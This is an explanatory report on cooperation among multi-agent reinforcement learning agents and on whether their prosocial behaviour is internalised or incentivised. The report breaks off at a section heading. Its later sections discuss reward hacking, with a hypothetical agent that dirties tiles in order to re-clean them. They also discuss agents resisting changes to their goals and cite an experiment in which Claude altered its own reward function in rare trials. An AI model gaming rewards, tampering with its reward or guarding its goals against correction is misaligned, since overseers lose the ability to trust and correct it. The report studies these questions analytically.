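# Prosocial behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning: internalised or incentivised

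## Learning agents, social dilemmas and prosocial behaviour

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward after some of its actions, and training makes the behaviour that led to more reward more likely. Researchers have used such agents to study cooperation since the 1990s, because behaviour that increases one agent's reward often reduces the rewards of others. Some groups of agents nonetheless learn to share, help, clean up or hold back.

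*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Cleanup, a social dilemma game in which five agents move about a grid containing an apple field and, some distance away, a river that waters it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning the river. As waste collects in the river, apples grow more slowly, and once the waste passes a certain level they stop growing. In some of the trained groups, two of the five agents consistently left the apples to clean the river, and the group's total harvest was large.

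An agent might clean because a reward, punishment or expected return still gives it an incentive to. Without that incentive, it will stop cleaning, given time to learn. Alternatively, training may have left the agent with a tendency to clean that no longer needs the incentive that produced it, which is roughly what it means for a disposition to be internalised. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. In this experiment, there was certainly an incentive during training, because Hughes and colleagues had given the agents a social preference, a term in the reward that depends on how others fare. This term reduced an agent's reward when it was ahead of its co-players. The apple count can't show whether the cleaning had come to depend on anything other than this incentive.

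### How a learning agent works

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, such as the coloured squares around it on the grid, and takes an action, such as stepping forward or firing a beam. The world then changes, and the agent gets a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The weights of the agent's neural network, which are adjustable numbers, determine this policy, and learning changes them.

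Agents can be trained in several ways. In Q-learning, a network estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that were followed by more reward than expected. Under either method, an action that tends to precede more reward becomes more common, regardless of why the reward follows.

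An agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now if γ = 0.99, a common setting, but for less than a ten-thousandth if γ = 0.9. An agent that cleans the river may later return to the field and eat apples that grew because of its own work, so it has more to gain from cleaning when γ is closer to 1.

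During training, rewards change an agent's weights. Designers usually stop these updates at deployment, leaving a frozen policy. The agent still responds to what it observes, such as a co-player aiming at it, but later fines or bonuses cannot teach it anything new. Saying that an agent cleans "because of the reward" can therefore mean that past rewards shaped its weights, or that it stands to gain from cleaning now. Once training stops, the first can be true without the second.

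The standard model of several agents learning in a shared environment is a Markov game. Each agent observes part of the current state and acts. The agents' combined actions determine how the state changes, possibly with some randomness, and each agent receives its own reward. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. Because they are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and behaviour that earned high rewards early in training may earn low rewards later.

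### Three small games

The simplest social dilemmas can be written as a table of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets S = 0.

| Own choice | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
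|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (co-player 3) | 0 (co-player 5) |
| Defect | 5 (co-player 0) | 1 (co-player 1) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever its co-player does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the co-player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Each player would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

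Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out the general conditions for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). There must also be at least one of two reasons to defect, both present in the Prisoner's Dilemma: greed, where exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it (T > R), and fear, where defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it (P > S).

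The related game Stag Hunt has fear but no greed, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in the version that Leibo and colleagues print. Chicken has only greed, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. If players do not randomise, Stag Hunt has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one player cooperates and the other defects.

Cooperation need not be a sacrifice. In Stag Hunt, a player that expects its partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. In Chicken, a player facing a certain defector gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and its cooperation benefits the defector only as a side effect. An observer therefore needs to know which game an agent is playing before attributing its cooperation to prosocial motives.

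### What self-interested learners did

Real cooperation takes many moves and some skill, and others can anticipate it, but a payoff matrix treats it as a single move. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, a Markov game whose policies can be sorted into cooperative and defecting ones, with long-run payoffs that satisfy the same inequalities as in a matrix-game social dilemma. An agent in such a game has to learn when and where to cooperate, as well as whether to (*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, 2026).

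Their two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, each had two independent Q-learners. In Gathering, the agents collect apples, worth 1 each, that reappear after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Removing the rival earns no reward, but it leaves the apples to the shooter. They varied how fast apples reappeared and how long a removal lasted, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted beam shots. The agents learned aggressive policies when apples were scarce and removals were long, and peaceful ones when apples were plentiful.

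In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. A larger bonus for joint captures, or a wider capture distance, led to more joint captures. To hunt together, some wolves found each other first and then went after the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues identified the dilemma in each game by taking policies trained in settings that led to cooperation or defection, playing them against each other, and building a payoff table from the scores. Where Gathering was a social dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. Wolfpack could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, depending on its settings.

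The changes they made to the agents are more informative. Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily in both games, which counts against the idea that patience leads to cooperation. In Gathering, an agent that removes a rival gives up some reward now for more later. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the extra capacity helping agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than eating apples peacefully, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. None of this requires an agent to consider its partner's welfare. In Gathering, "cooperation" means only that an agent seldom fires, and it has no reason to fire when apples return faster than one agent can eat them.

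Harvest adds a resource that a group can destroy. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), apples regrew at a rate that depended on how many other apples were nearby. An empty spot had a 10 per cent chance per step of growing a new apple if more than four others were nearby, a 1 per cent chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. A patch that agents stripped bare stayed bare until the episode ended. Agents could also tag one another with a beam that removed the target from play for 25 steps.

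A single learner on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group of independent learners went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, they moved haphazardly, found tagging useless and gave it up, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting. At the low point, they exhausted the stock about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random. From around episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and ended slightly above its starting level.

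The agents had learned to tag each other with a beam, although on a graph of total harvest this looks like learned restraint. When apples were scarce, an agent that tagged a neighbour could eat what the neighbour would have eaten. Tagging spread until, at any moment, enough agents were out of play for the apples to regrow as fast as the others ate them. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the groups harvested far less sustainably. When they gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent held a small territory, kept its apples growing and earned more than the other eleven, who mostly depleted the rest of the map. Late in training, a tagging policy earned more than a peaceful one however many others were peaceful, so universal tagging was the equilibrium, although average returns would have been highest with seven peaceful agents. Nine years on, *Gossip Agents* (2026) still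 attributes sustainability in Harvest to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint.

Unlike Harvest, which requires agents to hold back, Cleanup requires at least one agent to act, because each episode begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow. Self-interested learners do badly in Cleanup, even with newer algorithms. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO, a now standard policy-gradient method, first on their own rewards and then on a common reward, which gives every agent the group's total. In Cleanup, the agents' return was 0 with their own rewards and 970 with the common reward. In an open version of Harvest, the returns were 67 and 420.

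The zero may arise because their version needs at least three cleaners before apples grow, so an agent that tries cleaning alone gets no apples from it and does not learn to clean. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found that self-interested PPO learners did clean occasionally in another version, with five agents that could see the whole map. Those groups ate 248 apples per episode on average, with wide variation between runs, while the most productive groups with a social preference ate about 1,500. Self-interested learners therefore do clean, but only a little, and the amount depends on how soon their own cleaning brings them apples.

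### What counts as prosocial

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others or the group, whatever its motive. This definition deliberately requires less than the everyday sense of the word, because researchers can count clean river squares but not motives. If it required concern for others, they also couldn't describe an agent's behaviour as prosocial without first deciding what motivates it.

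If we define prosocial behaviour by its effect on the total harvest, tagging in Harvest would count as prosocial, because it keeps the orchard alive for the other agents even though it harms the one that is tagged. It is better to name the act and its beneficiaries each time. For example, leaving the last apple on a tree benefits everyone who comes by later, while tagging a rival benefits the tagger and the bystanders at the rival's expense.

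Prosocial behaviour is easily confused with four related ideas. One is coordination, in which an agent fits its actions to another's. The wolf that waits for its partner is coordinating, but it gives nothing up, because a joint capture earns it more reward than a solitary one. An agent can also use coordination to cause harm. In Gathering, for example, an agent has to track its rival's movements closely to hit it.

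Altruism also requires the actor to give up something it does not recover. Hughes and colleagues built a small test of this, modelled on the Dictator game of behavioural economics, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Two agents were in separate rooms, one of which held all the apples. The agent in that room could press a button to send all the uneaten apples to the other room. Self-interested agents did not press it. Agents whose reward fell when they were ahead of others pressed it significantly more often, although pressing could only lower their own apple count. This is altruism if only apples are counted, but pressing may have increased the full reward that trained these agents, which included the penalty for being ahead.

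Reciprocity makes help conditional on what the other agent has done. The textbook example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. A tit-for-tat player behaves just like an unconditional cooperator until its co-player defects.

An obedient agent's prosocial behaviour depends on the command it receives. Suppose an agent has been rewarded in training for doing whatever an on-screen signal indicates. When the signal indicates cleaning, the agent cleans and everyone eats, but it would dump waste just as diligently if the signal indicated that. In a cruder case, the agent has no alternative. To obtain cooperators for comparison, Hughes and colleagues altered the Harvest game so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas. These agents' restraint benefited the group as much as any other agent's would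 have.

### What the measures can and cannot detect

Reward per agent gives little information about a group, so Perolat and colleagues proposed group-level measures that much later work still uses. In these measures, Rᵢ is the total reward that agent i collects in an episode, N is the number of agents and T is the episode's length.

Collective return, which they also call efficiency, is the sum of all the Rᵢ, in their version divided by T. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality:

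E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

If all agents earn the same, every difference is zero and E = 1. If one agent out of five takes everything, E = 0.2. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a group that strips the trees early scores low. In the Harvest runs of Mohamed and colleagues, self-interested agents ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average, and the most sustainable group at step 349. Perolat and colleagues also measure peace, the average number of agents not in time-out.

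Each of these measures can be high for reasons unrelated to regard for others. Sustainability rose in Harvest because agents shot each other. Equality is high when everyone is equally badly off. The seven self-interested agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Harvest ruined the orchard and earned about 30 apples each, with the poorest earning 28.

Collective return does not show how work and rewards are divided among agents. In the Cleanup groups that ate about 1,500 apples, each agent's reward rose with the average earnings of its co-players. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout the run. In another kind of group, each agent's reward fell when it was earning more than its co-players, whose earnings it estimated from their observed behaviour. This group ate slightly fewer apples, 1,353, but shared the work and rewards more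 evenly. Its poorest agent earned about 250, and its two lowest earners did about half the cleaning, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports a similar drift towards specialisation among language models playing an open-ended version of Cleanup. For nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning from one trial to the next.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control that suggests that inferring motives from outcomes is risky. They measured Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing, and so favours groups that are both productive and fair. In Harvest, the highest score, 42, went to agents trained on a rescaled version of their own reward, with no information about their co-players. The best learner with a social preference scored 36. The researchers therefore do not treat welfare in that game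 as evidence of cooperation.

Counting acts measures the behaviour more directly. Guo and colleagues count the river tiles that agents clean in Cleanup and the apples left standing in Harvest. These counts can still mislead, because agents that they trained to favour others sometimes left apples for co-players and the harvest fell. In the extreme case, nobody ate anything while the count of standing apples stayed high. We also can't tell from even a perfect count of cleaned tiles why an agent cleans. It may be escaping a fine, expecting to eat the apples later, receiving reward for its co-players' meals, or following a tendency left over from training. Telling these apart requires changing the game, for example by abolishing the fine or fencing the cleaner off from the field, and then checking whether it still cleans.

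## What it means for a disposition to be internalised

We can learn something from removing the fine and watching the cleaner only if we know beforehand which result would count as internalisation. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied internalisation or a similar idea, but each of their accounts needs some changes before it applies to a neural network.

### Internalised motives in people

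Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, distinguishes motives by kind as well as by strength. Deci and Ryan (2008) call motivation autonomous when people act with a full sense of choice, and controlled when they feel pressure from seemingly external forces. Extrinsic motivation, which means acting for the sake of a further outcome, can still be autonomous. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) describes it as ranging from external control to true self-regulation.

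The theory marks four points on that range, which can be illustrated by a man who sorts his household rubbish. Under external regulation, he sorts it because the council fines people who don't. Under introjected regulation, he sorts it because he would feel guilty otherwise. Under identified regulation, he believes that sorting does some good, and under integrated regulation, this belief also fits with how he wants to live more generally. If he simply enjoyed sorting, his motivation would be intrinsic. "Intrinsic" has a different meaning in machine learning, where an intrinsic reward is any reward that the agent computes for itself. Such a reward could work like guilt as easily as like enjoyment.

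The guilty sorter needs neither a fine nor a witness, but he acts under pressure, so self-determination theory classes his motive as controlled. Most economists, however, would say that he has internalised the norm. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, the economist Gintis (2003) defines an internal norm as behaviour that internal sanctions, such as shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem, help to enforce. On his account, upbringing changes what people want, and not only their beliefs about how to get it. Someone who has internalised truthfulness will tell the truth even when she loses more than she gains by it.

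An experimenter can test Gintis's distinction by checking whether an agent stops cleaning when nobody can punish it, but there is no accepted way to find out whether the agent feels pressured.

A small model shows how an internal sanction works. Ann and Bill each decide how much to give to a common fund, anywhere from x = 0 to x = 1. Giving costs them x, and they and their neighbours all think that the right amount is 1. Each of them maximises

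u = −x − A(1 − x)² − B(1 − x)²

where A is the weight of a person's own discomfort at falling short and B is the weight of the neighbours' disapproval. Ann has A = 1 and B = 1, and does best by giving 0.75. Bill has A = 0 and B = 2, and also does best by giving 0.75. When the neighbours stop watching, B falls to zero for both of them. Ann then gives 0.5 and Bill gives nothing. Ann's gift shrinks too, so a partial drop after an incentive ends is compatible with a good deal of internalisation.

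Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, asked how people could have come to value following a norm for its own sake. In their simulations, individuals choose whether to join in collective work and whether to punish free riders. Norms initially have no weight in anyone's utility, but the capacity to internalise them can evolve. It evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting participation alone had little effect. Most individuals ended up with an intermediate degree of internalisation, though a few would make even extreme sacrifices for the group and a few were unaffected by norms.

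In these simulations, punishment is part of what makes internalisation evolve, and the two then operate side by side. Fines may therefore not explain all of an agent's cleaning, even in a world that still has them.

### Finks and masks

Philosophers ask the more basic question of what it takes for anything to have a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. According to the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. On this analysis, an agent is disposed to clean without a fine if it would clean if the fine were removed.

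This analysis faces several well-known counterexamples, all of which have counterparts in Cleanup. Packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking when struck, although the glass remains fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. A wall between the river and an agent disposed to clean it would mask that disposition in the same way. An object can also mimic a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if a man who hates the sound of styrofoam heard it and tore it up. An agent that cleans only on command would likewise mimic a disposition to clean unprompted.

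The most important counterexample here is the fink, a device that changes an object's disposition just as that disposition is tested. In one version, a device attached to a live wire makes it go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is disposed to conduct, but it would not conduct if touched. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) repaired the analysis by requiring the object to keep, for long enough, the intrinsic property that underlies its disposition. The wire would conduct if it were touched and kept its free electrons.

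A learning agent has a built-in fink, a mechanism that can change a disposition under the very conditions that would test it. Once the fine ends, the agent starts to collect new experience, which changes the weights that caused it to clean. Freezing the weights removes this fink, just as in Lewis's repair, but causes another problem.

### Three conditions

An internalised prosocial disposition is one that meets three conditions:

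- Persistence: the behaviour lasts when the agent can tell that the incentive is gone.
- No expected payoff: nothing that the agent expects to receive later explains the behaviour.
- Scope: the behaviour extends to new cases according to what matters to others, and not according to surface cues.

The definition includes the words "can tell" because ignorance can also make behaviour last. A driver who slows down for a speed camera without knowing it is broken has not internalised the speed limit. The definition includes "expects" because a payoff can explain behaviour even if the agent is wrong to expect it, as when someone returns a purse because she wrongly believes a camera is filming her. Payoffs here include favours, reputation and escape from punishment, but not guilt, which is part of the agent's own state. The guilty rubbish sorter therefore meets the definition, although Deci and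 Ryan would put this case on the controlled side.

People can internalise norms that have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, so scope is a different kind of condition. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (2026) describes a tradition in psychology that separates conventions, such as dress codes and table manners, from moral norms about harm. People treat conventions as changeable and dependent on context, and moral norms as much less so. Someone who could never eat with his fingers, even alone, meets the conditions of persistence and no expected payoff, but he has internalised a convention rather than concern for others.

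Scope matters even more for trained agents, because what designers reward is often only a means to what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions commonly mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A designer who wants everyone to eat may reward an agent for each tile it cleans. If apples later grow without clean water, an agent that learned to care about tiles will keep cleaning them, while one that learned to care about its co-players' meals will look for something more useful to do.

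Here is how the conditions apply to four cases.

| Case | Persistence | No expected payoff | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person returns a wallet unseen | Met | Met, if she expects no thanks or reward | Probably met, but one act cannot show it |
| A pure habit | Met for a time | Met | Not met |
| A patient reciprocator | Not met | Not met | Limited to those who can repay |
| An agent rewarded for others' welfare | Unknown until the reward stops | Not met while the reward is in force | Depends on what it learned |

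Suppose a woman finds a wallet on an empty path and posts it back anonymously, knowing that nobody saw her and that the owner can't thank her. She might still do this only with wallets. We would learn more from whether she also speaks up when someone undercharges her, which looks very different but matters to the other person in the same way.

An example of habit is a man whose employer used to fine staff for keeping lost property. He has put whatever he finds in the box by the door for so many years that he now does it without thinking. He continues after the employer announces the end of the fines, though he expects nothing in return. But he will still put a lost wallet in the box even if he knows that the cleaners have started emptying it into the rubbish. His habit follows a surface cue, the box, rather than the owner's interest.

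The patient reciprocator helps because its partner will help it later. If it learns that this is the last meeting, it has no further reason to help. This doesn't make it deceitful or unreliable, and its cooperation may be very steady in a long relationship, but that cooperation depends on the rewards of the relationship. By contrast, a person who repays a kindness to someone he will never meet again may have internalised reciprocity itself.

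The agent rewarded for others' welfare is the hardest to classify. If its reward is its own apples plus half of everyone else's, then, like the button-pressers of Hughes and colleagues, it is altruistic only if we exclude the second term from its own payoff. A similar ambiguity affects arguments about human selfishness. If self-interest means getting whatever one wants, every successful act is self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism notes that accounts defining self-interest by desires therefore usually count only desires about oneself. A desire for a friend to recover isn't selfish just because the recovery would satisfy it.

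A reward term for others' welfare counts as internalised only if it belongs to the agent the way a desire belongs to a person. In most experiments, the term is a line in the training program. The program adds it to the agent's own reward and uses the total to adjust the weights, and the agent may never have access to that total. Until the term is removed, it is an ongoing incentive by this report's definition, even if its content is unselfish, and we don't know what the policy has learned from it.

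### Frozen policies and learning policies

With people, persistence is usually informative. With a trained policy, it can be worthless, for a reason that the mathematics makes plain. A policy-gradient agent stores its policy as πθ(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observing o, where θ stands for the weights. Reward does not appear in this expression. It enters only during training, in the rule that changes the weights. In its simplest form, the rule is

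Δθ = α · Adv · ∇θ log πθ(a | o)

Here α is the size of the learning step, and Adv, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to raise the probability of action a.

Suppose that designers fine idle agents until they learn to clean, then freeze θ and remove the fine. If the fine was only a number in the training program, the agents observe what they observed before, so they act as they did before. They would do the same if the designers had started to fine cleaning. Because a frozen policy doesn't change when the reward does, continued cleaning is not evidence that the agents are committed to it.

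Some frozen policies can observe their incentives. Designers can include an agent's latest reward in its observations, and some punishments are visible, such as a co-player's beam. An agent that has learned to associate the beam with punishment can change its behaviour as soon as its co-players lose their beams, even with its weights frozen. If it keeps cleaning, that is some evidence that its disposition to clean is internalised.

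Leaving the weights free to change leads to the opposite mistake of concluding that a disposition was never internalised because further training removed it. Without a fine, only apples give reward, so repeated updates will favour harvesting them, whatever produced the cleaning. Enough of these updates will remove almost any disposition. A clerk whose employer punishes her honesty for ten years may become dishonest, but we would not conclude that she had never been honest. Removing all rewards, including apples, does not help either. Every action then earns nothing, so the advantage soon settles near zero and the weights barely change. The cleaning may continue because nothing corrects it.

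A report that cooperation "persists" is incomplete unless it states whether the weights could change, what the agent could observe of the incentive's withdrawal, which rewards remained, and how much new experience the agent had. It also needs a comparison, because an agent that takes ten thousand episodes to stop cleaning may have a persistent disposition or may just learn slowly.

*The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021) models a society in which some members lose utility when they fail in their social duty. Human subjects arrive at a laboratory experiment with their degree of internalisation already fixed, so only punishment can adjust. Both can adjust outside the laboratory, so behaviour in a short experiment may be a poor guide to behaviour over years. A test on frozen weights has the same limitation if the agent will keep learning after release.

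### Where a disposition could sit

How an agent behaves after an incentive ends also depends on which part of the agent produces the tendency. The tendency might be a habit, a direct link from an observation to an action, such as firing the cleaning beam whenever there is brown water ahead. Information about the fine or about who benefits has no effect on such a link.

The disposition might be a value estimate. A Q-learner cleans because its network assigns cleaning the highest value, and that estimate still includes the effect of past fines for idleness. Once the fines end, the estimate is out of date. A frozen Q-learner whose network can't observe the change will act on it indefinitely, and whether to call this an expectation of payoff is partly a question of terminology. If the estimate falls when the agent gets evidence that the incentive is gone, then the agent was cleaning because it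 expected the incentive.

It might also be an internal reward model, a component that has learned to predict the outside reward and can replace it. Unlike a stale value estimate, it keeps producing reward for new behaviour, so it can continue training the policy after the outside reward ends. At least one experiment, described in a later section, has built such an agent.

Finally, the agent may represent a goal, such as everyone having enough to eat, and choose actions by predicting whether they will achieve it. Only this kind of disposition can be relied on to find new means when the old ones stop working. Some older work on multi-agent systems assumed that all internalisation is like this. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* cites a definition of internalisation as a mental process that takes norms as input and produces new goals as output. The definition suits programs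 that keep an explicit list of goals, but a neural policy has no such list to inspect.

*How we learn social norms* proposes that a person can hold a norm as a personal value, as a belief about what most people do, or as a default for when they are unsure. Someone who holds it as a belief about the majority will presumably drop it once the majority does. They would then fail the persistence condition in a changing group, even though they would look principled in a stable one. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* points out that internalised norms save people from weighing costs and benefits each time, but make them somewhat less flexible.

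Behaviour alone often won't show where a disposition is located. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that votes for actions it believes will lead to some outcome, and adds that this describes only inputs and outputs, without implying that any part of the network is shaped like a motive or a belief. The three conditions are likewise meant to describe only what an agent would do, and finding out how it does it requires looking inside the agent.

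### Is every trained act done for reward?

One objection would make the whole inquiry pointless. It runs as follows:

1. Training changes a policy only by way of reward.
2. So if a trained agent helps others, it does so because helping led to reward.
3. Whatever acts because of reward acts for the sake of reward.
4. Acting for the sake of reward is responding to an incentive.
5. So no trained agent has an internalised disposition to help.

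The opening premise is roughly true of the agents in Cleanup, though starting weights and chance exploration also influence their behaviour. The problem is the inference from "because of" to "for the sake of".

Psychological egoists, who hold that people ultimately pursue only their own interest, make the same inference about human beings. One of their arguments, which Feinberg (1978) examines in *Psychological Egoism*, is that adults teach children to behave well by rewarding and punishing them, so good behaviour must always rest on the prospect of reward or the fear of punishment. Feinberg accepts that moral education probably can't do without rewards and punishments, but holds that it succeeds only when it produces people who do right because it is right. A child who has learned only that wrongdoing brings pain would fail the withdrawal test, because the child has no reason to behave when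 nobody can find out.

Feinberg's more general answer is that whether a motive is selfish depends on its aim, not its origin. The fact that all of a person's motives are their own doesn't show that they all aim at that person's own benefit. Nor does the pleasure people usually feel on getting what they want show that they wanted the pleasure. Feinberg borrows William James's comparison with an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its voyage even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

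Feinberg's distinction between origin and aim applies to machine learning, but his argument from satisfaction doesn't. He tells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who rescued some piglets from a slough and claimed to have done it only for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that the rescue could have brought Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared about the pigs. Reward in machine learning implies no such prior concern, because designers can attach it to any behaviour.

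The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson applied the distinction to evolution in *Unto Others* (1998). Natural selection favours parents who look after their young. It does not follow that parents want to spread their genes, or even to have the pleasure of a contented child. Sober and Wilson argue that a parent who wants the child to do well for its own sake cares for it more reliably, since a parent who helps only for pleasure will stop whenever helping gives none.

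The AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes the corresponding argument for trained agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever was happening in the network at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. The update rule above doesn't require the network to represent the button, let alone to aim at having it pressed. The robot need not come to aim at reward just because reward always followed, any more than a robot trained in a blue room need come to aim at blue walls.

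Turner would test whether an agent aims at reward by having it choose between reward without the task and the task without reward. He calls a robot a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses pressing a reward button over putting trash in the bin. He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The case of Q-learning is less clear, because a Q-learner ranks its actions by an estimate of reward.

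### Could a capable agent come to aim at reward?

The arguments so far show that a trained agent need not aim at reward, but they leave open whether it will. The best-known reply is a comment on Turner's essay by Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher. He argues that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training will tend to favour agents that aim at reward. The two policies earn the same only if reward always matches success at the task, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

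Wanting a clean river and wanting reward can easily lead to different behaviour. Suppose the program gives reward for each tile an agent cleans, and agents can also dirty tiles. An agent that wants a clean river will clean it and stop, but one that wants reward will dirty the tiles and clean them again, and training will reinforce this. Small discrepancies of this kind add up over millions of steps.

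Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. In the example, an agent that wants to clean as many tiles as possible earns just as much reward by dirtying them first, and it need not know that reward exists. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, adds that early training may settle the question. If reward and task coincide at first, an agent may come to want the task, and it may later avoid experiences that it foresees would change what it wants. Such foresight requires a fairly advanced agent, and the agents in Cleanup are not nearly that advanced.

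Turner has since partly changed his mind. In a later essay on his website about the language models of 2025, he still denies that reward is an agent's aim by definition, but he now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that some models will come to aim at it. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only late in training, after other motives had formed. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer by itself, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence that tampering was rare in that model, but weaker evidence of what the model was aiming at in the other trials. Turner concedes that different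 motives can produce identical behaviour and that nobody has a reliable way to test for them.

So the objection isn't a proof, but it may still be true of particular agents. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Redwood essay, explains that this matters because agents that behave alike in training can behave very differently in use, depending on what motivated them. An agent that cleans for reward, and can tell when reward is available, will stop cleaning when it isn't. Such an agent fails the persistence condition, and no argument about training can settle in advance whether a given agent is like that.

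### Yesterday's incentives

Someone might accept all this and still find the distinction shallow, because a trained agent's dispositions come from incentives. On this view, an "internalised" tendency is just the delayed effect of an incentive. Human kindness looks like an example, if it exists because kind ancestors left more descendants.

The objector is right about origins, but the distinction between internalised and incentivised dispositions concerns what the behaviour depends on now. Gintis stresses that animals pursue goals rather than maximise fitness. Evolution has shaped these goals to track fitness more or less accurately in a given environment, and animals keep pursuing them when the environment changes. People without internalised norms could copy the behaviour of those who have them, and Gintis notes that sociopaths often do, but only for as long as it suits them. So two people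 with the same evolutionary past can differ in whether their kindness depends on it benefiting them now.

His model also shows how a disposition that lowers fitness can survive. A gene for internalising norms lowers fitness by a small fraction, u, and people with the gene who pick up a useful norm, such as good work habits, have their fitness multiplied by 1 + t. With u = 0.05 and t = 0.2, they end up with a fitness of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, against 1 for people without norms. If they also internalise an altruistic norm that lowers fitness by a fraction s = 0.1, their fitness falls to 1.026, so the capacity to internalise norms still benefits them overall. Altruists do worse than neighbours who have only the useful norm, but altruism is stable in the model when s is smaller than g, a measure of how strongly schools, rituals and social pressure pass norms on to people who didn't learn them at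 home.

In that model, a person is kind even though it leaves her worse off on balance, and she would be kind unobserved. Kindness persists across generations because her society keeps teaching it, and if the teaching weakens until g is below s, altruism dies out. Her kindness is therefore internalised over her lifetime but depends on an incentive-like process over centuries. The same can be true of artificial agents, since developers may freeze a policy for a year and then resume training it under different rewards.

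The comparison with evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. This refutes the claim that trained agents must aim at reward, but it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning produces agents that want something else. Christiano considers humans weak evidence on that point, because the human brain does much more than search for behaviour that earns reward, and those other processes may explain much of what people care about, including their children.

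## Cooperation that pays the agent: repetition, reciprocity, reputation and partner choice

An agent rewarded only for its own gain can still learn to cooperate if cooperating now makes its co-players treat it better later. This can happen when it meets the same partner again, has a reputation, or can choose its partners (the next section covers payments between agents). Each of these mechanisms depends on a condition that an experimenter can remove, such as the co-player's ability to retaliate. If the agent then stops cooperating, it was cooperating for the later benefit.

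### The weight of the future

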